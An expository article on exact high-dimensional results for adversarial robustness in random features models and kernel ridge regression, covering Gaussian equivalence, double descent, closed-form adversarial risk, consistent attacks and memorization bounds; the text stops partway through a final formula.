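# Adversarial robustness in random features models and kernel ridge regression: exact high-dimensional results

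## The models and the limit in which they can be solved

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps its accuracy when someone slightly alters its inputs to cause errors. Neural networks do badly by this standard. A classifier that labels ordinary images almost perfectly can fail on copies with changes a person would hardly notice. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition, in which an adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, no longer than a chosen attack radius ε, for which the model assigns x + δ to a different class from x. In regression the output is a number rather than a class, so the attacker looks for the δ within the radius that makes the squared error largest. The adversarial risk is the expected value of this worst-case error on fresh data.

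### Why study simplified models

An exact theory for real networks is hard to derive because nobody has a general formula for the weights that training produces, and because finding the worst δ is a non-convex problem when the output depends nonlinearly on the input. In practice, researchers search for δ with local methods, which can miss harmful perturbations. These difficulties make it hard to tell whether a network's fragility comes from its width, its noisy labels or the way it was trained.

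*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) describes two lines of theory that conflict on how width affects robustness. Studies of linear models found that extra parameters make a model less robust under adversarial training, which fits the model to worst-case perturbed versions of the training inputs. Other work proved that a smooth curve through all the training data requires many parameters.

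Kernel methods and random features models offer a way to settle such questions. They are linear in the parameters that training adjusts, which gives a formula for the trained model, but nonlinear in the input, so they still somewhat resemble a network. Linear regression is simpler, but Hassani and Javanmard give two reasons to go beyond it. Its number of parameters equals the input dimension, so widening the model also changes the data, and its ordinary test error is lowest when it has far fewer parameters than samples. Kernel methods may also be worth studying for their own sake, since in experiments by Yadav and colleagues their accuracy fell more slowly under attack than that of networks trained in the standard way.

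### Kernel ridge regression

The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input xᵢ has d coordinates. Many of the exact results assume labels of the form yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ, a linear signal plus noise ξᵢ with mean zero and variance τ². The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors or uniform on the sphere of radius √d, so a typical input has length about √d and a perturbation of length 1 is small by comparison. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, instead puts the inputs on the unit sphere, where a perturbation of length 1 is as long as the input. Attack radii from the two conventions are comparable only after rescaling.

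A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, with the requirement that the n × n matrix of its values on any n inputs has no negative eigenvalues. Every kernel comes with a space of functions and a norm ‖f‖ on that space. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where the ridge penalty λ sets the price of a large norm. The search looks infinite-dimensional, but a classical result, the representer theorem, reduces it to n numbers: the minimizer always has the form f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x). Write K for the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. Then the fitted values are Kc and, as Dohmatob recalls, the squared norm is cᵀKc. The problem becomes the minimization of ‖y − Kc‖² + λcᵀKc, and setting the derivative to zero gives

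c = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

As λ shrinks to zero, the coefficients become c = K⁻¹y, provided K is invertible, and the model fits every training label exactly. Such a model is called an interpolator. Many functions may pass through the same n points, and this one is called the minimum-norm interpolator because it has the smallest norm among them. Since the coefficients are explicit, so is the gradient of f with respect to its input, Σᵢ cᵢ∇K(xᵢ, x), which determines how much a small perturbation can change the prediction.

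### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

A random features model is a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), with j running from 1 to N.

The first-layer weights wⱼ are random unit vectors that stay fixed while training adjusts the N output weights aⱼ. The activation function σ is nonlinear, such as the ReLU, max(z, 0). Rahimi and Recht introduced this construction to make kernel methods practical on large datasets. The overparameterization ratio N/n is the number of trained parameters divided by the number of samples.

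The tie to kernels is an exact identity. Collect the features of the training inputs in an n × N matrix Φ and minimize ‖y − Φa‖² + λN‖a‖². The solution is a = (ΦᵀΦ + λNI)⁻¹Φᵀy, and a line of algebra turns the resulting predictor into kernel ridge regression with the kernel

K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)σ(⟨wⱼ, x′⟩).

This kernel is an average over N independent draws. As N goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, it converges to its expectation over w by the law of large numbers, and the random features model becomes an ordinary kernel method. The training algorithm matters little here, because gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps) started from a = 0 converges to the solution with vanishing ridge, as Mei and Montanari (2019) note in *The generalization error of random features regression*. They also average the squared error over n and weight the penalty by N/d, so their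 λ is the λ above multiplied by d/n.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) arises when the first layer trains too, but barely moves. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, set out the argument in one step. Let θ₀ be the initial weights and θ₀ + b the trained ones. A Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨b, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

with the gradient taken in the weights. The right-hand side is linear in b, and its random features are the entries of the gradient at initialization. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of the gradients at x and x′. If only the first layer trains, it equals, up to scaling, ⟨x, x′⟩ times the average over neurons of σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)σ′(⟨wⱼ, x′⟩), and the linearized model has Nd parameters rather than N. Training in this regime is called lazy, and it is an accurate description of stochastic gradient descent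 when the width is large compared with some power of the sample size. For many random initializations f(x; θ₀) is close to zero, because the contributions of the neurons cancel; where it is not, the initial function stays in the prediction and adds its own sensitivity to perturbations.

These models are tractable but limited in what they can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues report that, for inputs on the sphere, random features with N of order d can capture only linear functions of the input, and the NTK model of the same width only quadratic ones. They also compared both models with a fully trained network on quadratic targets, given unlimited data. The error of random features generally stayed above zero for any number of neurons per dimension, while the NTK model reached zero error once N exceeded d. Below that width, the NTK model fitted the target along random directions, whereas the fully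 trained network found the most important directions and did better. A result about robustness in lazy models may therefore not hold for a network that learns its features.

### The proportional limit

Most of the exact results here come from the proportional limit, in which n, d and N go to infinity while N/d tends to a constant ψ₁ and n/d to a constant ψ₂. Classical statistics instead holds d constant as n grows. In the proportional limit, the number of samples per dimension stays finite, so noise in the estimate never averages out, and a model with N/n above 1 remains overparameterized as the problem grows.

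El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, recalls Marčenko and Pastur's standard example of how random matrices behave in this limit. The inputs have independent coordinates of variance 1, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. But the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix estimated from n samples spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 0.25 to 2.25 when n = 4d. The histogram of these eigenvalues converges to the same curve for almost every draw of the data.

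Risks become deterministic for a similar reason. Once the trained weights have a closed form, the test error is a combination of normalized traces and quadratic forms in such matrices. Each of these averages over a number of directions proportional to d, and no single sample, feature or noise term contributes more than a vanishing share. Mei and Montanari prove that the test error for a single dataset and a single draw of the features converges to a formula in ψ₁, ψ₂, the noise level, the ridge and a few constants of the activation function. The limit is also a good approximation at modest sizes. In their simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, averages over 20 runs lie almost on the theoretical curves.

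### Kernel matrices become nearly linear

When n is proportional to d, many nonlinear kernels lose most of their nonlinearity. Consider an inner-product kernel, K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩/d) for some smooth function h. With independent coordinates of variance 1, El Karoui proves that the kernel matrix on the training inputs satisfies

K ≈ (h(0) + h″(0)/(2d))·11ᵀ + h′(0)·XXᵀ/d + v·I, where v = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0).

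Here X is the n × d matrix of inputs and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The approximation holds in operator norm, meaning the largest singular value of the difference goes to zero, so both the individual eigenvalues and their histogram agree. The theorem also covers correlated coordinates if the covariance matrix has bounded eigenvalues. It requires slightly more than four finite moments, and h must have three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near the typical value of ‖x‖²/d.

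The proof is an entry-by-entry Taylor expansion of the kernel matrix. Two independent inputs in high dimension are almost orthogonal, so ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d has size about 1/√d when i ≠ j and one can expand h around 0 off the diagonal. The third-order terms have size d^(−3/2), and their root-sum-of-squares over all n² entries vanishes. The second-order terms have size 1/d, and their root-sum-of-squares does not vanish. El Karoui subtracts their mean, which accounts for the h″(0) term in the constant part, and shows that the largest eigenvalue of the remainder vanishes. On the diagonal, ‖xᵢ‖²/d is close to 1, so the kernel equals about h(1) where the linear formula would give h(0) + h′(0), and the difference is v.

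For the exponential kernel, h(t) = eᵗ, the gap v is e − 2, or about 0.72. With the approximation substituted into the formula for kernel ridge regression, the matrix to invert becomes the sum of a constant part, h′(0)XXᵀ/d, and (λ + v)I. This is linear ridge regression with an extra ridge of v, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularization. At λ = 0 the kernel predictor fits every training label exactly, including the noise, but on a fresh input it nearly agrees with a regularized linear fit that misses those labels. The two predictors differ by v·cᵢ at training point xᵢ, and this difference appears only at inputs far closer to xᵢ than a fresh draw would be.

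El Karoui doubts how far the result applies to real data. His assumptions force the inputs to lie near a sphere and to be almost orthogonal to each other, which images, for instance, need not be. The result also depends on how fast the sample size n grows with the dimension d. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) describes work in which n grows faster, between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for a whole number ℓ. In that range a kernel method can fit polynomials of degree ℓ, and the linear approximation no longer applies when ℓ is 2 or more.

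### Gaussian equivalence

A corresponding simplification holds for random features of finite width. Let G be a standard Gaussian variable and split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + μ⋆r(z), where μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)] and μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The remainder r(G) has mean zero and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with G. Gaussian equivalence is the fact that, in the proportional limit, one can replace the features σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) by

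uⱼ = μ₀ + μ₁⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + μ⋆gⱼ,

with independent standard Gaussian gⱼ, and obtain the same risk. At first sight this is odd, since r(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) is a fixed function of the input and contains no noise at all. Mei and Montanari offer a heuristic explanation: the remainders of two different neurons have a correlation of order 1/d, because their weight vectors are almost orthogonal, so to a model that can only take weighted sums of them they look like independent noise.

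Hassani and Javanmard use a shifted ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π), so that μ₀ is zero. The linear coefficient is μ₁ = E[G²; G > 0] = 1/2, since half of the variance of G comes from its positive values. The second moment of the unshifted ReLU is also 1/2, and subtracting its squared mean, 1/(2π), and μ₁² = 1/4 leaves μ⋆² = 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. Nearly three quarters of the variance of each feature is therefore linear in the input. In El Karoui's approximation of the infinite-width kernel, μ₀² multiplies the matrix of ones, μ₁² multiplies XXᵀ/d and μ⋆² multiplies the identity. Dividing by μ₁² shows that the ridgeless kernel predictor for this activation acts like linear regression on XXᵀ/d with a ridge of 1 − 2/π, about 0.36.

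An adversarial perturbation of x changes the true remainder r(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) but not the independent noise gⱼ that replaces it, so analyzing the attack directly on the Gaussian model would miss part of the increase in error. Hassani and Javanmard therefore first work out how much the worst perturbation adds to the error of the original nonlinear model, and only then replace its features with Gaussian ones.

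### The ordinary test error and double descent

With these tools Mei and Montanari solve the case without an adversary. They write the test error in terms of traces, express the traces as derivatives of the log-determinant of a matrix of size N + n, and remove one row and column at a time to see how its resolvent depends on itself. In the limit the whole random problem reduces to two coupled equations for two scalars,

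ν₁ = ψ₁ / (−z − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)) and ν₂ = ψ₂ / (−z − ν₁ − ζ²ν₁/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)),

where ζ = μ₁/μ⋆ and the ridge enters through z. The test error, measured against the noiseless target, tends to

‖β‖²·B + (τ² + F²)·V + F².

B and V are the bias and variance terms, and both are explicit ratios of polynomials in the product ν₁ν₂, ψ₁, ψ₂ and ζ. F² is the variance of the nonlinear part of the target. It appears once as an error that no choice of ridge can remove and once alongside τ², so the nonlinear part acts like label noise. In simulations with three targets, one linear with noise of variance 0.5 and two noiseless with a nonlinear part of variance 0.5, the test errors were almost the same. The theorem requires the ridge λ to be positive as the dimensions grow. Mei and Montanari take λ to zero afterwards and conjecture that this gives the error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

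The formula reproduces the double-descent curve. With a very small ridge, the test error first falls as the width N grows from zero, then rises to a sharp peak at N = n, where the model first can fit all the labels, and then falls again. At the peak, the equations for fitting the labels have essentially one solution, and its coefficients are very large. With more features, there are many exact fits, and the smallest norm among them decreases. The peak appears even without label noise, for example in a ReLU model with n = 3d and τ² = 0, because bias and variance both diverge there as λ goes to zero. Beyond N = n, both decrease strictly with width, and the test error approaches its minimum as N/n goes to infinity. Choosing the best ridge at each width removes the peak, so the error only decreases with width. For very wide models, the best ridge depends on the signal-to-noise ratio ‖β‖²/τ².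 With n = 10d and a ratio of 5, it is vanishingly small, so near-interpolation is optimal, while at a ratio of 1/10 a positive ridge does better. Hassani and Javanmard recover the same double-descent curve from their formula for adversarially trained models by letting ε go to zero.

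## How adversarial risk is defined and measured

For squared loss, the adversarial risk of a model f at attack radius ε is

AR(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − f(x + δ))² ].

The expectation is over a fresh pair (x, y), and the norm is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. Hassani and Javanmard describe the definition as a game in which the learner first commits to a model, and the attacker, who knows that model, then picks a separate δ for each test point. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, δ may depend on the label as well. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary test error, including label noise, and the risk never decreases as ε grows.

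### The closed form for linear models

For a linear model f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Let e = y − ⟨θ, x⟩ be the residual on the clean input. The perturbation turns it into e − ⟨θ, δ⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ⟨θ, δ⟩ lies between −ε‖θ‖ and ε‖θ‖. The attacker can reach either end by choosing δ parallel to θ, and takes the end that pushes the residual further from zero. The worst loss is therefore

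(|e| + ε‖θ‖)².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this identity and expand the square. With M² = E[e²] for the ordinary risk, the adversarial risk is M² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2ε‖θ‖·E|e|. If the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, then so is the residual, with variance M² = τ² + ‖θ − β‖². A standard Gaussian variable has a mean absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, which gives

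AR = M² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε·M‖θ‖.

This formula is from Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They let ‖β‖² and the noise variance grow in proportion to d, then divide every risk by d, so their numbers are comparable with those for a target of fixed norm.

The last term arises because the attacker adds to an existing error. Even when the data are not Gaussian, E|e| is at most M, and Ribeiro and Schön deduce that the adversarial risk is always between one and two times M² + ε²‖θ‖². For Gaussian data the factor is at most 1 + √(2/π), about 1.80, with equality when M = ε‖θ‖. Up to this factor, a linear model's test error and norm determine its robustness, and the non-adversarial theory already provides both.

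For attacks measured in other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖θ‖. For example, if the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖θ‖₁. Ribeiro and Schön show how much the choice of norm can matter with an example of many weak features. The label y is a standard Gaussian variable, and each of the d input coordinates equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d. A model with weight 1/√d on every coordinate predicts y with a mean squared error of 1/d, which vanishes as d grows. The weight vector has Euclidean norm 1, so a Euclidean attack of size ε shifts the prediction by at most ε. But ‖θ‖₁ is √d, so the coordinatewise attack can shift it by ε√d, and the adversarial risk grows in proportion to d. This growth is less alarming than it looks, because each coordinate has size about 1/√d, which a constant ε soon exceeds as d grows.

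A nonlinear model's gradient varies with the input, and in general no such formula exists. Hassani and Javanmard prove that for random features with a shifted ReLU, the worst-case loss has the same form in the proportional limit, with the norm of the model's gradient replacing ‖θ‖.

### The true function against the zero predictor

Take a target with ‖β‖ = 1, noise variance τ² = 0.5 and attack radius ε = 1. The true function ⟨β, x⟩ errs only by the label noise, so M² = 0.5 and its adversarial risk is

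0.5 + 1 + 2√(2/π)·√0.5 ≈ 2.63.

The zero predictor outputs 0 for every input, so no perturbation can affect it, and its adversarial risk is ‖β‖² + τ² = 1.5 at every radius. By this measure, the best possible predictor on clean data is far less robust than the zero predictor.

Whether the true function or the zero predictor has the lower adversarial risk depends on the radius ε. At ε = 0.1 the true function has a risk of 0.62 and the zero predictor 1.5, and the two tie at about ε = 0.58. Without label noise they would tie at ε = 1, since the true function would have a risk of ε² and the zero predictor a risk of 1. Noise lowers the radius at which they tie because it separates the label from the true function's prediction, and the attacker can always push the prediction further away. Javanmard and colleagues show that the linear model with the lowest adversarial risk is a scaled-down copy of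 β, rather than β itself or zero.

The true function has such a high adversarial risk because the label stays fixed while the input moves. If the attacker adds β to x, the correct answer and the true function's output both rise by 1, but the output is still compared with the label of the original input, so the rise counts as an error. When d = 100, a typical input has length 10, so this perturbation is only a tenth as long as the input, but it changes the correct answer by a full standard deviation of the signal.

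Keeping the label fixed is easy to defend for images, because a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after small changes to its pixels, so any change in the prediction is a mistake. A linear target, however, changes with every step along β. Adversarial risk in these models therefore includes both a model's response to irrelevant directions and its correct response to β.

### Attacks that leave the true answer unchanged

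One way to separate the two is to allow only perturbations that leave the target's value unchanged. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, call such perturbations consistent. For a linear target, they are the δ with ⟨β, δ⟩ = 0. If θ is split into a part along β and a part θ⊥ orthogonal to it, a consistent attack can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ⊥‖, so the closed form still holds with ‖θ⊥‖ in place of ‖θ‖. Donhauser and colleagues compare predictions with noiseless labels, so the true function has zero risk. They also point out that a model robust to consistent perturbations is robust to shifts of the same size in the mean of the data.

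Another remedy is to allow every δ but update the label to the correct value at x + δ. Then θ − β replaces θ in the attack term. The table applies all three rules to the example above, with τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1.

| Rule for the attack | True function | Zero predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ, original label kept | 2.63 | 1.50 |
| Any δ, label updated to its value at x + δ | 0.50 | 4.45 |
| Only δ orthogonal to β | 0.50 | 1.50 |

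The true function has the lowest risk under both alternatives. The zero predictor has the highest risk when the label moves with the input, because it does not respond to input changes that affect the label. Consistent attacks are difficult to use because they require knowing β. Donhauser and colleagues note that a learner who trained against such attacks would already know the direction of the target, and with noiseless labels would recover the target.

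Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, extend the idea to labels of ±1. Their model predicts the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩, and a consistent attack flips this sign while leaving ⟨β, x⟩ unchanged. Such an attack exists within radius ε exactly when

ε‖θ⊥‖ ≥ |⟨θ, x⟩|,

whereas an unrestricted attack needs only ε‖θ‖ ≥ |⟨θ, x⟩|. When the labels are noiseless, the error under consistent attacks of radius ε equals the usual robust error at the smaller radius ε‖θ⊥‖/‖θ‖. For a model whose correlation with the target is 0.5, this ratio is √0.75, or about 0.87. On standard Gaussian inputs with ε = 1, a consistent attack then exists for about 61% of inputs and an unrestricted one for about 68%. At this level of accuracy, the fixed label explains little of the model's fragility. It explains more as the model improves,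 because θ⊥ shrinks and ‖θ‖ need not.

Vilucchio and colleagues' condition is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same, since an attacker could also move some way along β without crossing the target's decision boundary. They therefore treat the consistent error as a lower bound on the damage from label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error as an upper bound. They also argue that consistent attacks never disappear entirely when n/d is finite. If the target's weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimator has some component orthogonal to β. A sparse or discrete target can be an exception, because enough data may allow exact recovery.

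### Measures based on the gradient

For nonlinear models, many results concern quantities simpler than the exact maximum, derived from the input gradient ∇f(x). These quantities differ in where the gradient is evaluated and in the direction of the perturbation.

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)|/‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs, and for a smooth function on a convex region it is the largest gradient norm. An attack of radius ε changes the output by at most εL, so the adversarial risk is at most (M + εL)². But a large L does not establish that the adversarial risk is high, because the function may be steep only where inputs almost never fall. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) rejects the Lipschitz constant as a measure of vulnerability for this reason.

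They use the gradient energy instead,

S² = E‖∇f(x)‖²,

which averages over inputs but still assumes the worst direction at each of them. For a linear function S and L coincide. They can be far apart for a quadratic function f(x) = ½xᵀBx, whose gradient is Bx (for symmetric B). On standard Gaussian inputs S² is the sum of the squared entries of B, while the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius √d is √d times the largest singular value of B. Let B = uuᵀ for a unit vector u, so that f(x) = ½⟨u, x⟩². Then S = 1 in every dimension, but L = √d, because the slope is steepest at x = √d·u, where hardly any data lie. The reverse weakness belongs to S: as an average, it may be small although a few inputs are very vulnerable.

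Gradient energy is tied to adversarial risk by a first-order expansion. If ε is small enough, f is almost linear within the attack radius, and the argument for linear models applies with ∇f(x) in the place of θ. The mean of the worst loss is then about

M² + 2ε·E[|e|·‖∇f(x)‖] + ε²S².

Dohmatob and Bietti prove that the mean squared change in the output under attack is ε²S² plus terms of higher order in ε. This change approximates the adversarial risk well only when the model is nearly perfect on clean data, so that the terms with M and e are negligible. That condition can hold in their setting, which has unlimited data and noiseless labels. With noisy labels, M² never falls below τ², and at small radii the middle term exceeds the S² term.

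The first-order approximation also requires a radius small enough that the curvature of f has little effect. For f(x) = ½⟨u, x⟩², the largest change within radius ε is ε|⟨u, x⟩| + ε²/2, with a mean square of ε² + √(2/π)·ε³ + ε⁴/4. At ε = 0.1, the first-order value ε² is about 8% too low. At ε = 1, the first-order value is 1, while the exact value is 2.05.

The average also does not measure whether different inputs share a vulnerable direction. Dohmatob and Bietti consider the matrix J = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ], whose trace is S². The largest eigenvalue of J determines how much harm an attacker can do by applying the same perturbation δ to all inputs. For a linear function, this eigenvalue equals S². For f(x) = ‖x‖²/(2√d), S² is 1 but the largest eigenvalue is only 1/d, so an attack works only if it is tailored to each input.

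Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prefer the sensitivity at a test point,

‖x‖·‖∇f(x)‖.

Suppose an attacker can add a perturbation of norm up to η‖x‖ to the input x. To first order, this changes the output by at most η‖x‖‖∇f(x)‖. If η is a constant and outputs are of order 1, a robust model needs a sensitivity ‖x‖‖∇f(x)‖ of order 1. The factor ‖x‖ makes this measure independent of the units of the data. Like gradient energy, it is a first-order quantity, so it may be inaccurate for perturbations proportional to the input, which may be long enough for the gradient to change along them.

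Perturbation stability measures a model's sensitivity to random perturbations rather than worst-case ones. Bombari and colleagues describe it as the average of |⟨∇f(x), δ⟩| over points x and perturbations δ drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. In high dimension, a random δ is almost orthogonal to the gradient, so the average is only about √(2/π)·ε‖∇f(x)‖/√d. The worst δ has a larger effect by a factor of √(πd/2), which is about 12.5 at d = 100 and 125 at d = 10,000. A model can therefore be stable by this measure and still have a high adversarial risk, which is why Bombari and colleagues do not regard results on perturbation stability as directly comparable with theirs.

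### Converting between data scalings and attack radii

Dividing every input by √d reduces its norm from √d to 1 and makes the same function change √d times as fast per unit of distance. The table shows how this rescaling affects a function with gradient norm G.

| Quantity | Inputs of norm √d | Inputs of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of a given perturbation | ε | ε/√d |
| Radius equal to a fraction η of the input's norm | η√d | η |
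| Gradient norm | G | √d·G |
| Gradient energy | S² | d·S² |
| Sensitivity | √d·G | √d·G |
| Largest first-order change in the output | εG | εG |
| Gradient norm of a linear function with unit variance | 1 | √d |

For data of norm √d, a fixed radius ε corresponds to a proportional radius η = ε/√d. The entry for linear functions comes from the variance of ⟨a, x⟩. If x is uniform on the unit sphere, its squared coordinates add up to 1, so each has mean 1/d and ⟨a, x⟩ has variance ‖a‖²/d. The gradient of ⟨a, x⟩ is a, so unit variance requires a gradient of norm √d.

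Hassani and Javanmard, Javanmard and colleagues, and Donhauser and colleagues keep the radius ε fixed while inputs have norm about √d. Vilucchio and colleagues state their classification results for inputs of norm about 1, a target of norm √d and a radius of order 1/√d, which the table converts to the same convention. Under this convention, an attack changes a linear function of unit variance by at most ε in any dimension. Bombari and colleagues instead set the radius to η times the norm of the input. At η = 0.1, the same linear function can change by 1 when d = 100 and by 10 when d = 10,000, so it counts as vulnerable however accurate it is.

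Bombari and colleagues justify their scaling with the example of an image with d pixels in which the attacker changes every pixel by a given amount. The norms of the perturbation and the image then both grow like √d, and robustness should not depend on the resolution. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) also compares the perturbation with the typical norm of the input, and calls an attack small if the ratio tends to zero. By that standard ε = √(d/log d) is small for standard Gaussian inputs, although an attack of this size changes the output of a unit-variance linear function by an amount that grows without limit. Vilucchio and colleagues choose their radius by its effect. In their linear problem with inputs of norm 1, a radius that shrinks faster than 1/√d has no effect in the limit, and one that shrinks more slowly can flip every label.

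### The Poincaré inequality

The proportional convention has a consequence that holds for every differentiable function on the sphere, linear or not. Let x be uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The Poincaré inequality, a classical result, bounds the variance of a function by its gradient energy:

Var f(x) ≤ E‖∇f(x)‖² / (d − 1).

Here ∇f(x) may be the gradient along the sphere, without its radial part. Dohmatob also uses this version to measure robustness. For a linear function of unit variance, the energy along the sphere is exactly d − 1, so the two sides are equal and no function with the same variance has a smaller gradient energy.

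A function whose gradient norm is of order 1 on the unit sphere therefore has a variance of order 1/d and is nearly constant there. Bombari and colleagues assume a stronger property of their data, which uniform inputs on the sphere satisfy. On the unit sphere, this property means that a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−c·d·t²/L²), for some constant c > 0. On the sphere of radius √d, a function with a gradient norm of order 1 can have a variance of order 1, because the factor d − 1 in the inequality becomes (d − 1)/d.

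A nearly constant function cannot accurately predict a target that varies. If the target has variance 1 and the model has variance v, their mean squared difference is at least (1 − √v)². With d = 1,000 and a gradient energy of 1 on the unit sphere, v is at most about 0.001, so the model's error against the noiseless target is at least 94% of the zero predictor's. These models therefore cannot be both accurate and robust to perturbations proportional in size to the input, whatever their width or training method.

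A function with a moderate Lipschitz constant can fit the training data perfectly. Independent random inputs on the unit sphere lie about √2 apart, unless their number is exponentially large in the dimension d. One can therefore place a cone of radius 1/2 and height yᵢ on each training input without any overlap, and set the function to zero everywhere else. This function fits every label exactly, and the slope of each cone is only 2|yᵢ|. However, a new input almost always lands outside all the cones, where the function is zero.

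## Memorization: why fitting label noise makes a model steep

Standard kernel methods usually cannot fit noise as harmlessly as the function built from cones. In 2021, Dohmatob proved that when a kernel model fits noisy labels too closely, its gradient at a typical new input is large and grows with the number of samples.

### The premises and the bound

Dohmatob assumes that the inputs are independent and uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and that the labels are noisy enough to keep the lowest test error any function can reach, R⋆, above a fixed positive constant. In his main example, the labels are yᵢ = ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ + ξᵢ, where ‖β‖ ≤ 1 and ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance τ², so R⋆ = τ². The assumption also covers ±1 labels set by fair coin flips independent of the inputs, for which R⋆ = 1.

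Let R̂(f) be the mean squared error of f on the training data. A model f memorizes the data if R̂(f) ≤ R⋆/2, though any other fixed fraction of R⋆ would also work. The true function has a training error of about τ² because it does not fit the label noise. A model can get far below that only by fitting the noise in its training labels.

The model must also have the form f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of the kernel functions at the training points. By the representer theorem, this covers kernel ridge regression at every penalty, the minimum-norm interpolator, and the minimizer of any other training loss plus an increasing function of the norm. The kernel must be K(x, x′) = h(⟨x, x′⟩), where h has three continuous derivatives at 0 and h′(0) is not zero, and n/d must stay below some constant less than 1.

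Write S(f) for the square root of the gradient energy, with the gradient taken along the sphere. Under these premises, with probability tending to 1, every such function satisfies

S(f) ≥ κ·(R⋆ − R̂(f))·√n,

up to logarithmic factors, where the constant κ > 0 depends on the kernel and on n/d but does not shrink as n grows. For an interpolator R̂ is zero, so S is at least of order R⋆√n. The bound holds for all choices of the coefficients at once, so a different loss function does not avoid it. It applies to infinitely wide random features and NTK models with the ReLU activation. For ReLU random features, the kernel is h(t) = (t·arccos(−t) + √(1 − t²))/π when scaled so that h(1) = 1, and h′(0) is 1/2.

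### The proof

The proof first shows that a memorizing function has a large norm. The Rademacher complexity of the functions with ‖f‖ ≤ r measures how well they can fit noise. It is the average, over random signs sᵢ = ±1, of the largest value of (1/n)Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) that any of these functions reaches. For a kernel, this largest value is exactly (r/n)√(sᵀKs), and its average is at most r√(h(1)/n). Standard generalization theory then bounds the gap between test and training error by a constant times r/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for all these functions at once. Since no test error is below R⋆, a function with training error R̂ needs a norm of order (R⋆ − R̂)√n or more.

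A large norm does not yet imply a steep function. To connect the two, Dohmatob uses the Poincaré inequality, by which S² is at least d − 1 times the variance of f over fresh inputs. For large d the difference between d − 1 and d is negligible. The variance is a quadratic form in the coefficients, so

S(f)² ≥ cᵀCc ≥ λ_min(C)·‖c‖²,

where C is d times the covariance matrix of the n kernel values K(xᵢ, x) when x is random and the training inputs are fixed. The smallest eigenvalue of C therefore determines whether large coefficients must produce a steep function. A fresh input x is almost orthogonal to each training input, so K(xᵢ, x) is about h(0) + h′(0)⟨xᵢ, x⟩ and C is close to h′(0)²XXᵀ. As n and d grow, its smallest eigenvalue tends to h′(0)²(1 − √(n/d))². This limit is positive because h′(0) is not zero and n is smaller than d.

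The last step is to show that a large norm requires large coefficients. Since ‖f‖² = cᵀKc, the norm is at most √λ_max(K) ‖c‖, where λ_max(K) is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If this eigenvalue is bounded, then ‖c‖ is also of order √n and the bound follows.

This last step has a gap. Dohmatob takes El Karoui's approximation of the kernel matrix and drops its constant part, h(0)·11ᵀ, because adding a rank-one matrix does not change the limiting histogram of the eigenvalues. But the constant part makes the largest eigenvalue at least about n·h(0), or n/π for the ReLU kernel. With an eigenvalue that large, the argument loses a factor of √n and no longer gives a useful result.

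A shorter argument from the paper's appendix, slightly modified, closes the gap and also removes the logarithms. The fitted values are Kc, and they lie within √(nR̂) of the labels y. Subtract the average from both. This eliminates the constant part of K, and the rest of the matrix has a bounded norm, so fitting labels of a given size requires coefficients of a given size. For an interpolator the result is

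S(f) ≥ σ_y√n · h′(0)(1 − √(n/d)) / (h′(0)(1 + √(n/d))² + v),

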